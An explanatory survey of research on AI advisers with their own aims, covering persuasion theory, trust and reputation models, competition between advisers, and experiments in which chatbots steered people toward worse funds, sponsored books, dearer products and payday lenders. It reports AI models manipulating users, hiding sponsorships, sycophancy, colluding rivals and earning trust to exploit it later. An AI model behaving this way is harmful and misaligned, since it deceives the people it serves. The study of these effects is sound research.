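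In the model, the truth is a string of n bits. For example, each bit could represent a product, with a 1 if it suits the customer. The customer guesses every bit and wants as many correct guesses as possible. The adviser sees the whole string and wants her to guess 1 as often as possible, whatever the truth. It commits to a signalling scheme that she knows. When a bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, she guesses 1.

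Yachbes and Tardos prove that if the adviser uses a scheme that is best for itself, the advised person's expected score is at most 3/2 times what she would get from her prior alone. Let R₀ be her expected score without advice, and P the expected number of 1s in the string. The proof has three steps.

1. For each bit, add one point if she guesses correctly and one if she guesses 1. The total is never more than 1 plus the true bit. Adding up all the bits, her score plus the adviser's score is at most n + P, so the more the adviser is sure to get, the less room there is for her.

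2. The adviser can always get a certain amount with a simple scheme. It draws a second string at random from the prior and shows her both strings without saying which is real. Each is equally likely to be real, so she guesses 1 wherever at least one of them has a 1. If a bit is 1 with probability p, this happens with probability 2p − p². On that bit alone, the adviser could never get more than 2p or 1, whichever is smaller, and 2p − p² is always at least halfway from p to that maximum. If M is the sum of the maximums, the adviser's score is at least (P + M)/2.

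3. The adviser's best scheme must do at least as well as the simple one. Her score is therefore at most n + P − (P + M)/2. Since R₀ equals n + P − M, this simplifies to:

her score ≤ R₀ + (n − R₀)/2

Here n − R₀ is the number of mistakes she would expect to make alone, so the advice can remove at most half of them. She gets at least half the bits right without advice, so the limit is at most 3/2 of R₀. For ten products that each have a 30% chance of suiting her, she would get 7 right on average alone and at most 8.5 with the misaligned adviser. With an aligned adviser that knew the answers, she would get all 10 right.

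The person taking the advice may gain nothing from it. If the bits are independent, the adviser can use the prosecutor's method on each one separately and get its maximum of M. By the first step, she then gets only as many bits right as she would without advice. If the bits are close to independent, she can gain only a little.

Links between the bits can help her, because the adviser has to use one message for all of them. Yachbes and Tardos construct a six-bit example in which she would get 3.1 bits right alone and 3.9 with the adviser's best scheme. One of the scheme's messages leaves her certain of four bits and undecided about the other two, so she gets five right. The adviser would prefer to reveal less, but the possible strings overlap, so it can't keep her undecided about every bit it wants her to guess as 1. It would get 5.8 guesses of 1 if it could treat the bits separately, but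 it gets only 5, a loss of 0.8 that equals her gain in correct guesses.

The ratio of 3.9 to 3.1 is about 1.26, which rules out a general limit of 5/4. The best possible limit is unknown. No case reaches exactly 3/2. Under the formula, that would require every bit to have a 50% chance of being 1, and then the adviser could get a 1 on every bit by saying nothing.

These results put an upper limit on what a person can gain from a misaligned adviser, but they don't guarantee that she gains anything. The limit is also based on the scheme that is best for her among those equally good for the adviser, and the adviser has no reason to choose that scheme over the others.

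### Winning trust and then using it

A customer who deals with the same adviser many times can learn from its record, but a misaligned adviser can benefit from behaving well for a while. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models an adviser whose motives are uncertain and who can show that it is reliable only through its actions. The adviser benefits from building a reputation with accurate, valuable advice, and in some situations it benefits from exploiting that reputation.

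In the product example, a good record can be weak evidence that an adviser is aligned. Suppose half of advisers are aligned, and three-quarters of the misaligned ones give honest advice while the stakes are small. After the buyer receives honest advice, the chance that her adviser is aligned rises only from 50% to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.375), or 57%. That is just enough for her to follow its advice on a large purchase, and she is then right 70% of the time, no more often than if she never bought. If she thought that only one in ten misaligned advisers would give honest advice at first, she would put the chance at 91% and expect to be right 94% of the time.

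*Trust and betrayals* studies a patient player who wants to win the trust of a series of short-sighted opponents but gains by betraying them. Pei proves that this player can never do as well as it would if it could commit to a strategy in advance. When it does about as well as it can, its strategy is also not stationary, meaning that its behavior depends on what has happened before. So an auditor who measured how often such an adviser misled people in one period could not assume the same rate in the next.

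A good record matters only to people who find out when an adviser has misled them. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, an assistant's record made no difference to participants who never learned the right answers, so a misaligned adviser would not need to earn a reputation with them.

### When users stop checking

Finding out whether an adviser is misaligned usually takes effort. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) treats trust as checking less often, and models repeated interactions between a population of users and a population of AI developers. Developers can pay to make their AI safe, or release an unsafe version and risk a penalty. Some users always adopt the AI, some never do, and some check it and stop using it if it is unsafe. Others check until they have seen several safe rounds in a row, and then check only occasionally. Users and developers tend to copy whoever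 in their own group is doing better.

In one set of simulations, a developer earned 4 per round from each user who adopted its AI. Safety cost 0.5, and the penalty for an unsafe AI was only 0.1. A user who never checked was worth 3.5 per round to a safe developer and 3.9 to an unsafe one. But a user who checked would leave an unsafe developer after the first of ten rounds, which cut its average from that user to 0.39 per round. Releasing an unsafe AI was therefore more profitable than releasing a safe one only if more than about 89% of adopters had stopped checking.

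Each user saves money by leaving the checking to others, which becomes a problem when checks are expensive. When checking was cheap in the simulations, enough users stayed alert that developers made their AI safe, even though the penalty was lower than the cost of safety. When a check cost 0.5, the population went through cycles in which users stopped checking, developers cut corners, and users became wary again. When it cost 1, most users at first adopted the AI without checking, developers exploited them, and adoption collapsed.

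The cycles and the collapse come from simulations. Bashir and colleagues also prove which outcomes are stable, meaning the population returns to them after a small disturbance. The outcome where AI is safe and everyone uses it without checking is stable only if the penalty for unsafe AI exceeds the cost of safety. If unsafe AI harms its users, the outcome where AI is unsafe and nobody uses it is also stable, whatever the penalty. A population that has lost trust may therefore stay that way even after a regulator introduces adequate penalties.

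*Welfare Modeling with AI as Economic Agents* (Lalmohammed, 2025) describes a simulation in which trust and welfare rise together. However, the simulation includes no misaligned advisers, and each approval from a user makes the AI more reliable.

### The trust trap

An adviser can also keep someone reliant on it without meaning to exploit her. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models a personal assistant that learns its user's values from her past behaviour while the world changes. She is drawn towards the values that would serve her best in current conditions, but the assistant pulls her back towards the ones it learned. How often she uses it depends on how closely its values match hers, not on how well either set suits current conditions. The researchers call the result a "trust trap", in which she keeps relying on an assistant that agrees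 with her while both fall behind the changing world.

For one user and a world that changes at a steady speed v, the model gives simple formulas:

user's distance from the best values = v(α + λ)/(λw)

distance between user and assistant = v/λ

Here α is the strength of the assistant's influence, λ is how fast it updates its picture of her, and w is how fast she learns from the world. Only the first formula contains α, so a more influential assistant leaves her further behind but seems to match her just as well. She therefore gets no signal to use it less.

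With the paper's default settings, she would be 0.04 units behind if the assistant had no influence, 0.08 at the default influence of 0.1 and 0.24 at an influence of 0.5. In the model, her chance of using the assistant is 99.8% in all three cases. Tomašev and colleagues prove that under steady change, more influence always makes the combined results of user and assistant worse.

In a simulation of a sudden change, a population with weakly influential assistants recovered quickly, while one with strongly influential assistants remained badly adapted and kept using them. The simulation ended 120 steps after the change, so the second population may have been recovering slowly rather than permanently stuck. Under the single-user equations, a user would eventually catch up if the world stopped changing, with the remaining distance halving about every 32 steps at an influence of 0.1 and every 89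 steps at 0.5. An assistant that updated faster would hold her back less.

### Can a rational user talk herself into a false belief?

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations that might seem to contradict the floor. A user starts out undecided between a true and a false hypothesis and talks to a chatbot for 100 rounds. In each round, she voices one of the hypotheses, with a probability equal to her current belief in it. The chatbot then privately sees two pieces of evidence, each 60% likely to point to the truth. An impartial chatbot reports one of the two at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever evidence best supports what she just said, making it up if necessary.

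The researchers counted how often she became at least 99% sure of the false hypothesis. When she believed the chatbot was impartial, this almost never happened if it really was impartial, but it happened in half of conversations if it was always sycophantic. With the always-sycophantic chatbot, she ended up believing the truth about as often as if she had guessed. The harm came from her certainty, which could lead her to do something drastic that she would not have done while undecided, such as cancelling a vaccination. A chatbot that only selected among true facts misled her less often, but still more often than an impartial one.

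The floor didn't apply to this user, because she was wrong about the adviser. Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and estimated how often it was. This second user became certain of something false far less often than the first. But when between 10% and 50% of the chatbot's replies were sycophantic, she still did so more often than with an impartial chatbot. Very sycophantic chatbots misled her less, because she soon noticed the pattern.

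That result is consistent with the floor because the simulations compare a sycophantic chatbot with an impartial one, while the floor compares advice with no advice. The floor is also an average over all the chatbots she might use, so a particular one can still mislead her more than she expects. By Bayes' rule, if she starts out undecided and is right about how common each degree of sycophancy is, she will become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99.

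## Can competition between misaligned advisers protect the person they advise?

A person who can't find an aligned adviser may still be able to consult several misaligned ones. If their biases differ, one may gain by revealing what another would rather hide. Courts use this idea when they let a prosecutor and a defence lawyer argue the same case, and it is also a traditional argument for a free press. But *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) shows that competition can also leave people less informed.

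### When rivals stay silent

In Gentzkow and Kamenica's example, two companies each sell a drug that works for 20% of consumers. Half of consumers buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy a drug only if it will probably work for them. Each company can either tell every consumer whether its drug would work for her or say nothing. If both say nothing, each sells to 25% of consumers. If both tell, each sells to 34%. But if only one tells, it sells to 20% and its silent rival sells to 40%, partly to people who have learned that the other drug won't work for them.

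Each company therefore does better by staying silent, whatever the other does, so consumers learn nothing. If the two colluded to maximise their total sales, they would tell consumers everything.

Competition fails here because each company can reveal information only about its own drug. If each could also reveal whether its rival's drug works, full disclosure would be an equilibrium. More generally, Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that collusion can never be more informative than competition, whatever the advisers want, if and only if each adviser alone can add any further information the whole group could produce.

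However, rivals who can describe only themselves sometimes do disclose information. Au and Kawai's *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) models advisers who compete for one customer by disclosing the quality of their own proposals. As the number of rivals grows, each discloses more, approaching full disclosure. In a laboratory experiment also titled *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye (2021) found that two competing senders who took turns revealed more in total than a single sender did.

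Predicting what competing advisers will do is hard in general. *Multi-Sender Persuasion* (Hossain, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proves that even with two advisers, finding one adviser's best scheme given the other's is NP-hard, so no known method solves all large cases in a reasonable time. But one equilibrium is often easy to find. If the decision-maker has a single best action in every state and the advisers have enough distinct messages, they can all reveal that action, and none can then change her decision alone. Other equilibria may exist, however. In simulated games, Hossain and colleagues found schemes that the advisers preferred to full disclosure and that none could improve on with a small change.

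### Biases that cancel out

A useful guarantee therefore has to cover every equilibrium, including the ones that suit the advisers. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, which they revised in 2026, offer such a guarantee. It requires that some weighted average of the advisers' payoffs comes close to the payoff of the person they advise. The set of all such averages is called the convex hull. In symbols, there must be weights w₁ to w_k, none of them negative and together adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action a and state of the world y:

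−ε ≤ w₁U₁(a, y) + … + w_kU_k(a, y) + c − u(a, y) ≤ ε

Here u is the person's payoff, U₁ to U_k are the advisers' payoffs, and ε (epsilon) is the largest mismatch. No single adviser has to be close to aligned, and nobody has to know the weights.

Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults AI models that each favour one company's drug. Suppose there are two drugs, A and B, and 60% of patients need A while 40% need B. The doctor scores 1 for prescribing the right drug and 0 for the wrong one. Each adviser gets the same score plus a bonus of 2 whenever she prescribes its sponsor's drug, so each does best when its own drug is prescribed to everyone. Whichever drug she prescribes, exactly one of the two advisers gets the bonus, so the average of their payoffs is always her score plus 1, and the condition holds with ε = 0.

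The biases can differ in strength. If A's adviser had a bonus of 4 and B's adviser had a bonus of 0.5, weights of 1/9 and 8/9 would balance them. However, the advisers' payoffs must depend at least slightly on whether patients get the right drug. If the advisers gained only from sales, no weighted average of their payoffs would distinguish a patient who needed A from one who needed B.

The condition also fails if company A sponsors both advisers. Every weighted average then includes the full bonus of 2 for drug A and no bonus for drug B. Even the best choice of c leaves ε = 1, as large as the doctor's whole scale.

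### Why one adviser breaks the silence

Suppose both advisers know which drug each patient needs but say nothing. The doctor then prescribes A to everyone and is right 60% of the time. The table shows the average payoffs per patient if both stay silent and if either starts telling the truth.

| | Both silent | One tells the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Adviser that favours A | 2.6 | 2.2 |
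| Adviser that favours B | 0.6 | 1.8 |

The adviser that favours B gains by telling the truth, so silence is not an equilibrium. The same reasoning rules out any other arrangement that serves the doctor badly. The advisers' average payoff is always her score plus 1, so if the truth would raise her score, it would raise their average payoff by the same amount. At least one adviser would therefore gain by switching to the truth.

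If both advisers favour A, each gets 2.6 from staying silent and 2.2 from telling the truth, so neither deviates from silence. Both telling the truth is also an equilibrium, because neither adviser can mislead her while the other is truthful, but both advisers prefer the silent equilibrium.

When the match is approximate, it adds an error of up to ε before the deviation and up to ε after it, so the person's payoff is within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned adviser would give her. A bonus of 0.1 shared by both advisers would give ε = 0.05, so it could lower the doctor's payoff by at most 0.1.

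### What the person has to do

Collina and colleagues prove the guarantee for three kinds of user. One kind consults every adviser and makes perfect use of what she hears. The guarantee holds for her only if a single aligned adviser could lead her to the best action given everything that she and the advisers know, for example by passing on all its information. She would then take the same action whichever adviser told her the truth, so it makes sense to add up what each adviser would gain from telling the truth.

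Another kind of user doesn't always choose the best option. She reports honestly how good she expects each option to be, and her chance of choosing an option is proportional to e^(λ × expected payoff). The higher λ (lambda) is, the more reliably she picks the best one. With λ = 10 and two options with expected payoffs of 0.8 and 0.6, she picks the better one 88% of the time. An aligned adviser then only has to give her good estimates of each option's payoff, because small errors in them barely change her behaviour.

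To show that conversation would produce good estimates, Collina and colleagues assume that the advised person's information and the advisers' information are substitutes, meaning that each is less useful to someone who already has the other. Even with this assumption, the guarantee is very weak for conversations of realistic length. With two options and a 1% allowance for conversations that fail to reach agreement, the formula limits the error in the person's estimates to less than the whole payoff scale only after 600 million rounds. Real conversations may work far better than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't show that they do.

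The guarantee that seems closest to practice covers a user who tests all the advisers and then consults only the one that serves her best. It needs no assumption about what an aligned adviser could teach her. If she were badly served, some adviser would prefer the decisions she would make with an aligned adviser's help, and could win her over by offering the same help. The advisers compete because even those she rejects still care about her decisions.

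In all three versions, the advisers have to respond to each other. Collina and colleagues show what can happen if they don't, with an example in which a judge hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. Of 300 defendants, 200 are guilty, so she convicts by default. The prosecutor wants convictions and the lawyer wants acquittals, but both gain more from a correct verdict. Their payoffs add up to the judge's.

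If the prosecutor and the lawyer each plan as though the other did not exist, the prosecutor reveals nothing, and the lawyer chooses an investigation that clears all 100 innocent defendants and 100 of the guilty ones. The judge is then right in 200 cases, the same number as if she had convicted everyone. If the prosecutor took the lawyer's investigation into account, he would gain by exposing the guilty defendants it cleared. Asking several chatbots may therefore achieve little if their developers don't adjust to one another.

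### Do mixtures of models match people's preferences?

Collina and colleagues tested whether combinations of imperfect advisers come close to a person's preferences. For ethical judgements, they had GPT-4.1-mini rate 1,000 actions as an ordinary person would, and used those ratings in place of a real person's. They created 100 advisers by rewording the instructions to the same model. For films, they compared 100 simulated advisers with the average ratings of real viewers.

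The best weighted combination of all 100 advisers had about 52% less squared error than the best single adviser on ethical judgements, and about 75% less on films. It gave weight to only about 18 advisers for ethics and 26 for films. A simple average of the film advisers did worse than the best single one. Results were similar when the starting characters were more varied, such as a utilitarian, a legal analyst and a fan of action films.

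They also compared the answers of nine language models with those of Americans in four opinion polls, using 50 randomly chosen respondents for each poll. The best combination of models again came closer to people's answers than the best single model did.

These tests make the condition more plausible, though they don't establish that it holds. They measure average error, but the theorem depends on the largest mismatch over all actions and states. Also, most of the simulated advisers were failed attempts to imitate an ordinary person, and none had a product to sell.

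In separate simulations, the researchers calculated the equilibria of small games in which a user picks one of up to six advisers. Her payoff sometimes equalled the theoretical minimum but never fell below it, and it was usually higher when the advisers' combined aims matched hers more closely. Adding a second adviser often helped considerably. The summary of the 2026 ICML conference paper, also titled *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, adds that competition does not always help when the convex hull condition fails. The advisers in these games were tables of payoffs that followed the theory's rules, so the results are weak evidence of how companies or chatbots would compete.

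### Biases that advisers share

Collina and colleagues suggest that the condition could arise by accident. If developers all try to build an aligned adviser and their errors are random, the errors should average out. By the paper's formula, with 1,000 combinations of action and state, 530 independent advisers would be enough to give a 95% chance that the simple average of their payoffs was within 0.1 of the user's payoff for every combination. A well-chosen weighted average might get that close with fewer advisers, but only a handful of companies build leading models.

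Those models' errors are also unlikely to be independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. The overlap was substantial, and greater for more accurate models.

That study concerns mistakes about facts, which affect the guarantee differently from shared aims. The theorem compares competing advisers with an aligned adviser that has the same information. If they have all learned the same falsehood, the aligned adviser would pass it on too, so the guarantee can hold while the user gets bad advice. But if similar training also gives models similar aims, the convex hull condition may fail, and adding more models of the same kind won't restore it.

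Commercial motives can overlap as well. Suppose some of the doctor's patients need no drug, and each adviser gets a bonus of 2 if she prescribes its own drug and nothing if she prescribes neither. The average bonus is then 1 for either drug and 0 for no drug, so the advisers' biases cancel when she chooses between the drugs, but a bias toward prescribing remains. More rivals would reduce that bias, since with ten companies and ten drugs the average bonus for each drug would fall to 0.2.

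More rivals would not help if every adviser gained from the same behaviour. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that developers who profit from engagement have a conflict of interest whenever engagement does not serve users' welfare. If all of them earn more when a user keeps chatting, no weighted average of their interests removes that bias. Advertising could create another shared motive. According to *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI and Microsoft say that sponsored content should not influence their chatbots' ordinary answers, and in 2026 Senator Edward Markey questioned seven AI companies about their advertising safeguards.

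### Collusion and broken promises

The theorems assume that each adviser acts alone. In the doctor's case with equal bonuses, collusion would not hurt her. The adviser that favours B gains 1.2 per patient by telling the truth, and the one that favours A loses only 0.4 as a result, so A's company could not afford to pay its rival to stay silent.

With bonuses of 4 and 0.5, telling the truth would gain B's adviser 0.6 and cost A's adviser 1.2. A's company could therefore pay B's company 0.9 per patient to keep its adviser from telling the truth. Both companies would be better off, and the doctor would go on prescribing A to everyone. The convex hull condition still holds exactly in this case, so meeting it isn't enough to protect her from such a deal.

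Advisers could also change after the person has evaluated them. The theorems require each adviser to commit to a fixed way of conversing, which Collina and colleagues justify on the grounds that training a new model is expensive. They accept that "cheap talk" models, in which advisers make no such commitment, may become more relevant as AI systems become more changeable.

Suppose the doctor tests both advisers, finds that the one that favours B tells the truth, and signs a contract with it. With a bonus of 2, the adviser earns 1.8 per patient by staying honest. If it could switch to recommending B for everyone without her noticing, it would earn 2.4, and she would be right only 40% of the time. She is therefore protected only if she can test the adviser again and leave.

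Competition doesn't protect a user who consults one adviser without comparing it with others, because a rival can't win her over with better advice. Users who do compare advisers may still choose badly. The theory assumes that they know how each adviser would respond to them and can work out how well it would serve them, which is hard if they never find out whether its advice was right.

### Many users with different aims

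Four of the same researchers extended the theory to many users in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026). The paper compares advisers that can treat each user differently with advisers that must treat everyone alike.

Competing advisers that must treat everyone alike can end up telling users nothing useful. In one hypothetical case, two advisers know which investment will succeed, and they serve the same two investors. One adviser gains 1/3 if the first investor picks that investment and 2/3 if the second stays out of the market. The other adviser's payoffs are the same with the investors swapped. If both advisers say nothing, both investors stay out and each adviser gets 2/3. If either reveals the answer, both investors use it and each adviser gets only 1/3, so neither speaks.

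If the advisers can speak privately, each gains by informing the investor it wants to succeed. Both investors then learn the answer, although the advisers end up with 1/3 each and would have preferred that both stay silent. Collina and colleagues prove that with personalised advice, every user does nearly as well as she would with an aligned adviser, under two conditions. Each adviser's payoff must be roughly a sum of separate parts, one per user, and for each user, some weighted combination of the advisers' parts for her must match her own payoff. A new user with unusual aims can undermine the existing users' guarantees if advisers must treat everyone alike, but not if advice is personalised.

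Opinion-poll data gave some support to the condition for personalised advice. Combinations of models matched the views of demographic groups better as the researchers added models, but some groups remained harder to match. Among political groups, people who called themselves very conservative were consistently the hardest to match.

The extension also allows advisers to have different information, but it compares them only with an aligned adviser that knows just what they all know. If only company A has the full trial results for its drug, the guarantee doesn't ensure that the doctor will learn them. Gentzkow and Kamenica's drug example has the same weakness. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (2026) offers a possible remedy when advisers know little about their rivals' proposals, such as when professors each recommend their own student for a job. It proves that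 the decision-maker can make honesty an equilibrium by committing to a rule that partly randomises her choice.

Personalisation helps in this theory because every user compares the advisers on offer. An adviser that could recognise users who never compare would have no competitive reason to give them honest advice. If it had to treat everyone alike, the users who did compare might protect those who didn't.

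## How far can an AI adviser with a stake in the outcome change what people buy?

The theory of persuasion describes what an adviser with its own aims could achieve with a rational listener. Recent experiments have tested such advisers on real people choosing funds, books and clothes. In the clearest of these, *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), people chose between two investment funds, one of which paid less than the other whatever the market did.

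### Two funds, one always worse

Each investor received 100 units of play money in each of six periods, with 400 units worth £1. She decided how much to put into a fund every period, and the rest went into a savings account without interest. She then chose between two funds that tracked the same invented share index. Fund A took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value. Fund B took 6 units from each payment but only 3% of the final value. If she paid in x units each period, she would end up with:

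Fund A: (x − 2) × 0.91 × growth

Fund B: (x − 6) × 0.97 × growth

The growth term depends only on the index, so it is the same for both funds and can't change which one pays more. With payments of 100 units, the terms before it come to 89.18 for Fund A and 91.18 for Fund B, so Fund B pays more in a boom or a crash. With payments of 50 units, they come to 43.68 and 42.68, so Fund A always pays more. The funds pay the same at 66.7 units. Because one fund is better in every outcome, the researchers could call a choice wrong without knowing how much risk the investor was willing to take.

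The experiment had 3,700 participants, of whom 2,300 were investors and the rest played advisers or banks. Investors fixed their payments before they saw the exact fees, so advice could affect only the choice of fund. One group chose without advice. Another chatted with GPT-5 mini, which the researchers had told to promote a randomly chosen fund. They gave the chatbot no arguments to use and did not tell investors about the instruction. Without that instruction, the same model identified the better fund in 99% of 1,000 trial questions.

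A third group used the same chatbot but learned that it came from their bank, and that another participant, playing the bank, would get a bonus that depended on which fund they chose. The researchers did not say how large the bonus was or which fund earned it. A fourth group chatted with another participant, who earned £2.50 if the investor chose the fund the researchers had assigned. Finally, 200 investors chatted on the same terms with people who said they worked as financial advisers.

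Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. The table shows the share who did so with each kind of adviser.

| | Adviser promoted the better fund | Adviser promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Paid amateur | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Paid professional | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Compared with no advice, the neutral chatbot raised the share of correct choices by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. If an investor couldn't tell which kind of chatbot she had, more than about 55% of them would have to promote the better fund for the advice to improve her chance of choosing correctly, a threshold like the one in the earlier product example. Presenting the chatbot as the bank's made no detectable difference.

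The chatbot clearly outperformed the amateurs at promoting both the better and the worse fund. The evidence that it outperforms professionals is much weaker, since only about 100 investors per kind of fund faced a professional. When professionals promoted the worse fund, their results did not differ significantly from those of the two chatbot groups combined.

Among investors who paid in at least 67 units, 88% chose Fund B, the better fund for them, without advice, but only 48% did so when a chatbot promoted the worse fund. These investors scored higher on financial literacy, so Greubel and colleagues doubt that literacy alone protects people. But many of these investors may have been right by luck. Without advice, 72% of those who paid in less also chose Fund B, which was the wrong fund for them. Most people in both groups probably chose the fund with the lower percentage fee, as the researchers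 suggest, so the chatbot may have talked them out of a rule of thumb rather than a calculation.

That rule of thumb also explains why good advice helped the smaller investors so much. On their own, 28% of them chose the better fund, compared with 74% when the neutral chatbot promoted it and 86% when the bank's chatbot did.

### Why did the chatbot persuade more people than the amateurs did?

Greubel and colleagues searched the transcripts for an explanation of the chatbot's advantage over the human advisers. Conversation length did not explain it, since most investors sent only one message to either kind of adviser. The chatbot mentioned fees somewhat more often than the human advisers (91% of chats, compared with 81%) and used more analytical language, but neither difference accounted for its advantage.

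The researchers then had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each adviser was, on a scale from 1 to 9, without telling it which advisers were human. The chatbot averaged 6.2 and the humans 4.7. Each extra point on the scale was associated with a 6.6-percentage-point higher chance that the investor chose the promoted fund. When the researchers adjusted for this score, the chatbot's advantage fell from 12.2 percentage points to 2.2, but it was 6.3 when they also adjusted for differences in language.

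This explanation is nearly circular, because it amounts to saying that the chatbot persuaded people by being persuasive. The same model was also both adviser and rater, though ratings by Claude Haiku 4.5 gave similar results. Investors knew whether their adviser was a person or an AI, so some may have followed the chatbot because they expected it to be good with numbers.

Investors who used the neutral chatbot were noticeably less satisfied when it promoted the worse fund, but still fairly satisfied. They rated their satisfaction at 3.75 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.08 when it promoted the better fund.

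### Sponsored books and dearer shirts

Most purchases have no option that is worse in every outcome, so other experiments measure how often people choose the product the adviser favours. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers made a random fifth of the books on offer "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 235b, Gemini 3 Pro or DeepSeek v3.2.

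| | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books listed first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The right-hand column shows the average share of the books people named as promoted that really were promoted, with anyone who noticed no bias scored as zero. Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time, so moving the books into a chat window and listing the sponsored ones first had little effect on what people chose. Instructing the model to persuade people led them to choose more sponsored books, and it worked about equally well with all five models. Persuasion was less effective when the model hid it,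 but it was also harder to notice.

The models rarely invented facts. They wrote an average of 67 more words about each sponsored book than about the others, and they added warnings and reservations about the alternatives. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the model expressed more of these reservations, and Salvi and colleagues found that criticizing the alternatives predicted a sponsored choice better than praising the sponsored book did. These are correlations, because the models chose their own tactics in each conversation.

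The experiment is better evidence that the chatbot steered people than that it harmed them. The researchers assigned sponsorship at random, so the sponsored books were on average as good as the rest. Participants could swap their book for $1, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as anyone else, which Salvi and colleagues take as a sign of real conviction. But only 30–39% of each group kept a book, although the average price in the catalogue was $7.40. Most people valued their choice at less than a dollar, which may be why it was so easy to change.

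An earlier experiment, *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), used a GPT-4 shopping assistant to steer people toward one of two novels by Haruki Murakami.

In *The price of advice*, Zac and Gal ran an experiment in which 265 participants each had €15 in winnings to spend on an item of clothing on Amazon, and could keep the change. They used ordinary search, ChatGPT, Gemini, or a version of ChatGPT that the researchers had told to steer them towards more expensive products. Those using the steering chatbot spent over €1 more on average than those using ordinary search, but bought items with similar customer ratings. Ratings are a rough measure of quality, so the more expensive items may have been better in ways that ratings don't capture.

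People who used the ordinary chatbots also spent more than those who searched, though nobody had told those chatbots to raise spending. Zac and Gal attribute this partly to the products each tool showed, since Amazon's search favours bestsellers while chatbots favour established brands, which often cost more. An adviser can therefore cost people money without having a stake in what they buy. The chatbot users reported lower trust and found the task harder, yet spent more, which is another case where trust scores did not match behaviour.

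*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu et al., 2025) studied assistants with more hostile aims. The 233 participants rated four options in imaginary situations, talked to GPT-4o for at least ten turns and rated the options again. One option was meant to be the best and the other three harmful, such as a low-priced fitness tracker with an expensive subscription. A manipulative assistant had secret instructions to push one of the harmful options.

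In the shopping scenarios, participants with the manipulative assistant switched to a harmful option in about 61% of cases. The paper gives both 28% and 36% as the figure for a neutral assistant. In scenarios about emotional problems, such as a conflict with a friend, the rates were 42% with the manipulative assistant and 13% with the neutral one. Giving the assistant a list of psychological tactics did not increase the harm. Most people with a manipulative assistant still called it helpful (87% in the shopping scenarios, compared with 98% for the neutral one).

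These choices had no real consequences, and it is not clear that participants saw the harmful products as worse, since even with the neutral assistant they switched to a harmful product in more than a quarter of the shopping cases. The results for the two funds are much stronger evidence that an AI adviser made people's decisions worse.

### What do language models do for a sponsor?

In most of these experiments, the researchers ordered the chatbot to promote something. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested what models do when a company only encourages them to favour its sponsors. They set up 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site, where each could recommend either a sponsored flight or a comparable one at about half the price. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

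In a second test, the customer asked to book with an airline that was not a sponsor, but every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative. In a third, a customer in financial trouble asked for advice. The model's instructions encouraged it to promote payday lenders (which offer very expensive short-term loans) if this was necessary for the customer's benefit. The table gives results for some of the newest models in the study.

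| | Recommended the dearer sponsored flight | Did not disclose that an alternative was sponsored | Recommended a payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 35–38% | over 60% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 70% | 61–76% | over 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–99% | over 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 65–74% | over 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 95–100% | 0–1% |

The middle column covers only cases in which the model raised a sponsored alternative. The ranges span richer and poorer customers and different amounts of reasoning. No model did well on all three tests. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, almost never suggested a payday loan, but it also almost never disclosed a sponsorship. The researchers found no false statements about the flights themselves, so the models, like the prosecutor in the theory of persuasion, influenced the customer mainly through which facts they gave her.

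In other respects, the models differed from the theory's senders, because their recommendations did not depend only on the company's profit. They recommended the more expensive flight to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026), which partly repeated the study, found that raising the site's commission from 1% to 20% changed GPT-3.5's recommendation rate by at most seven percentage points, while raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80. The model seems to have treated the instruction as a general hint and followed it when the customer could afford the ticket.

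When Wu and colleagues told models to serve only the customer, most recommended the sponsored flight less often. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often, in many cases over 90% of the time.

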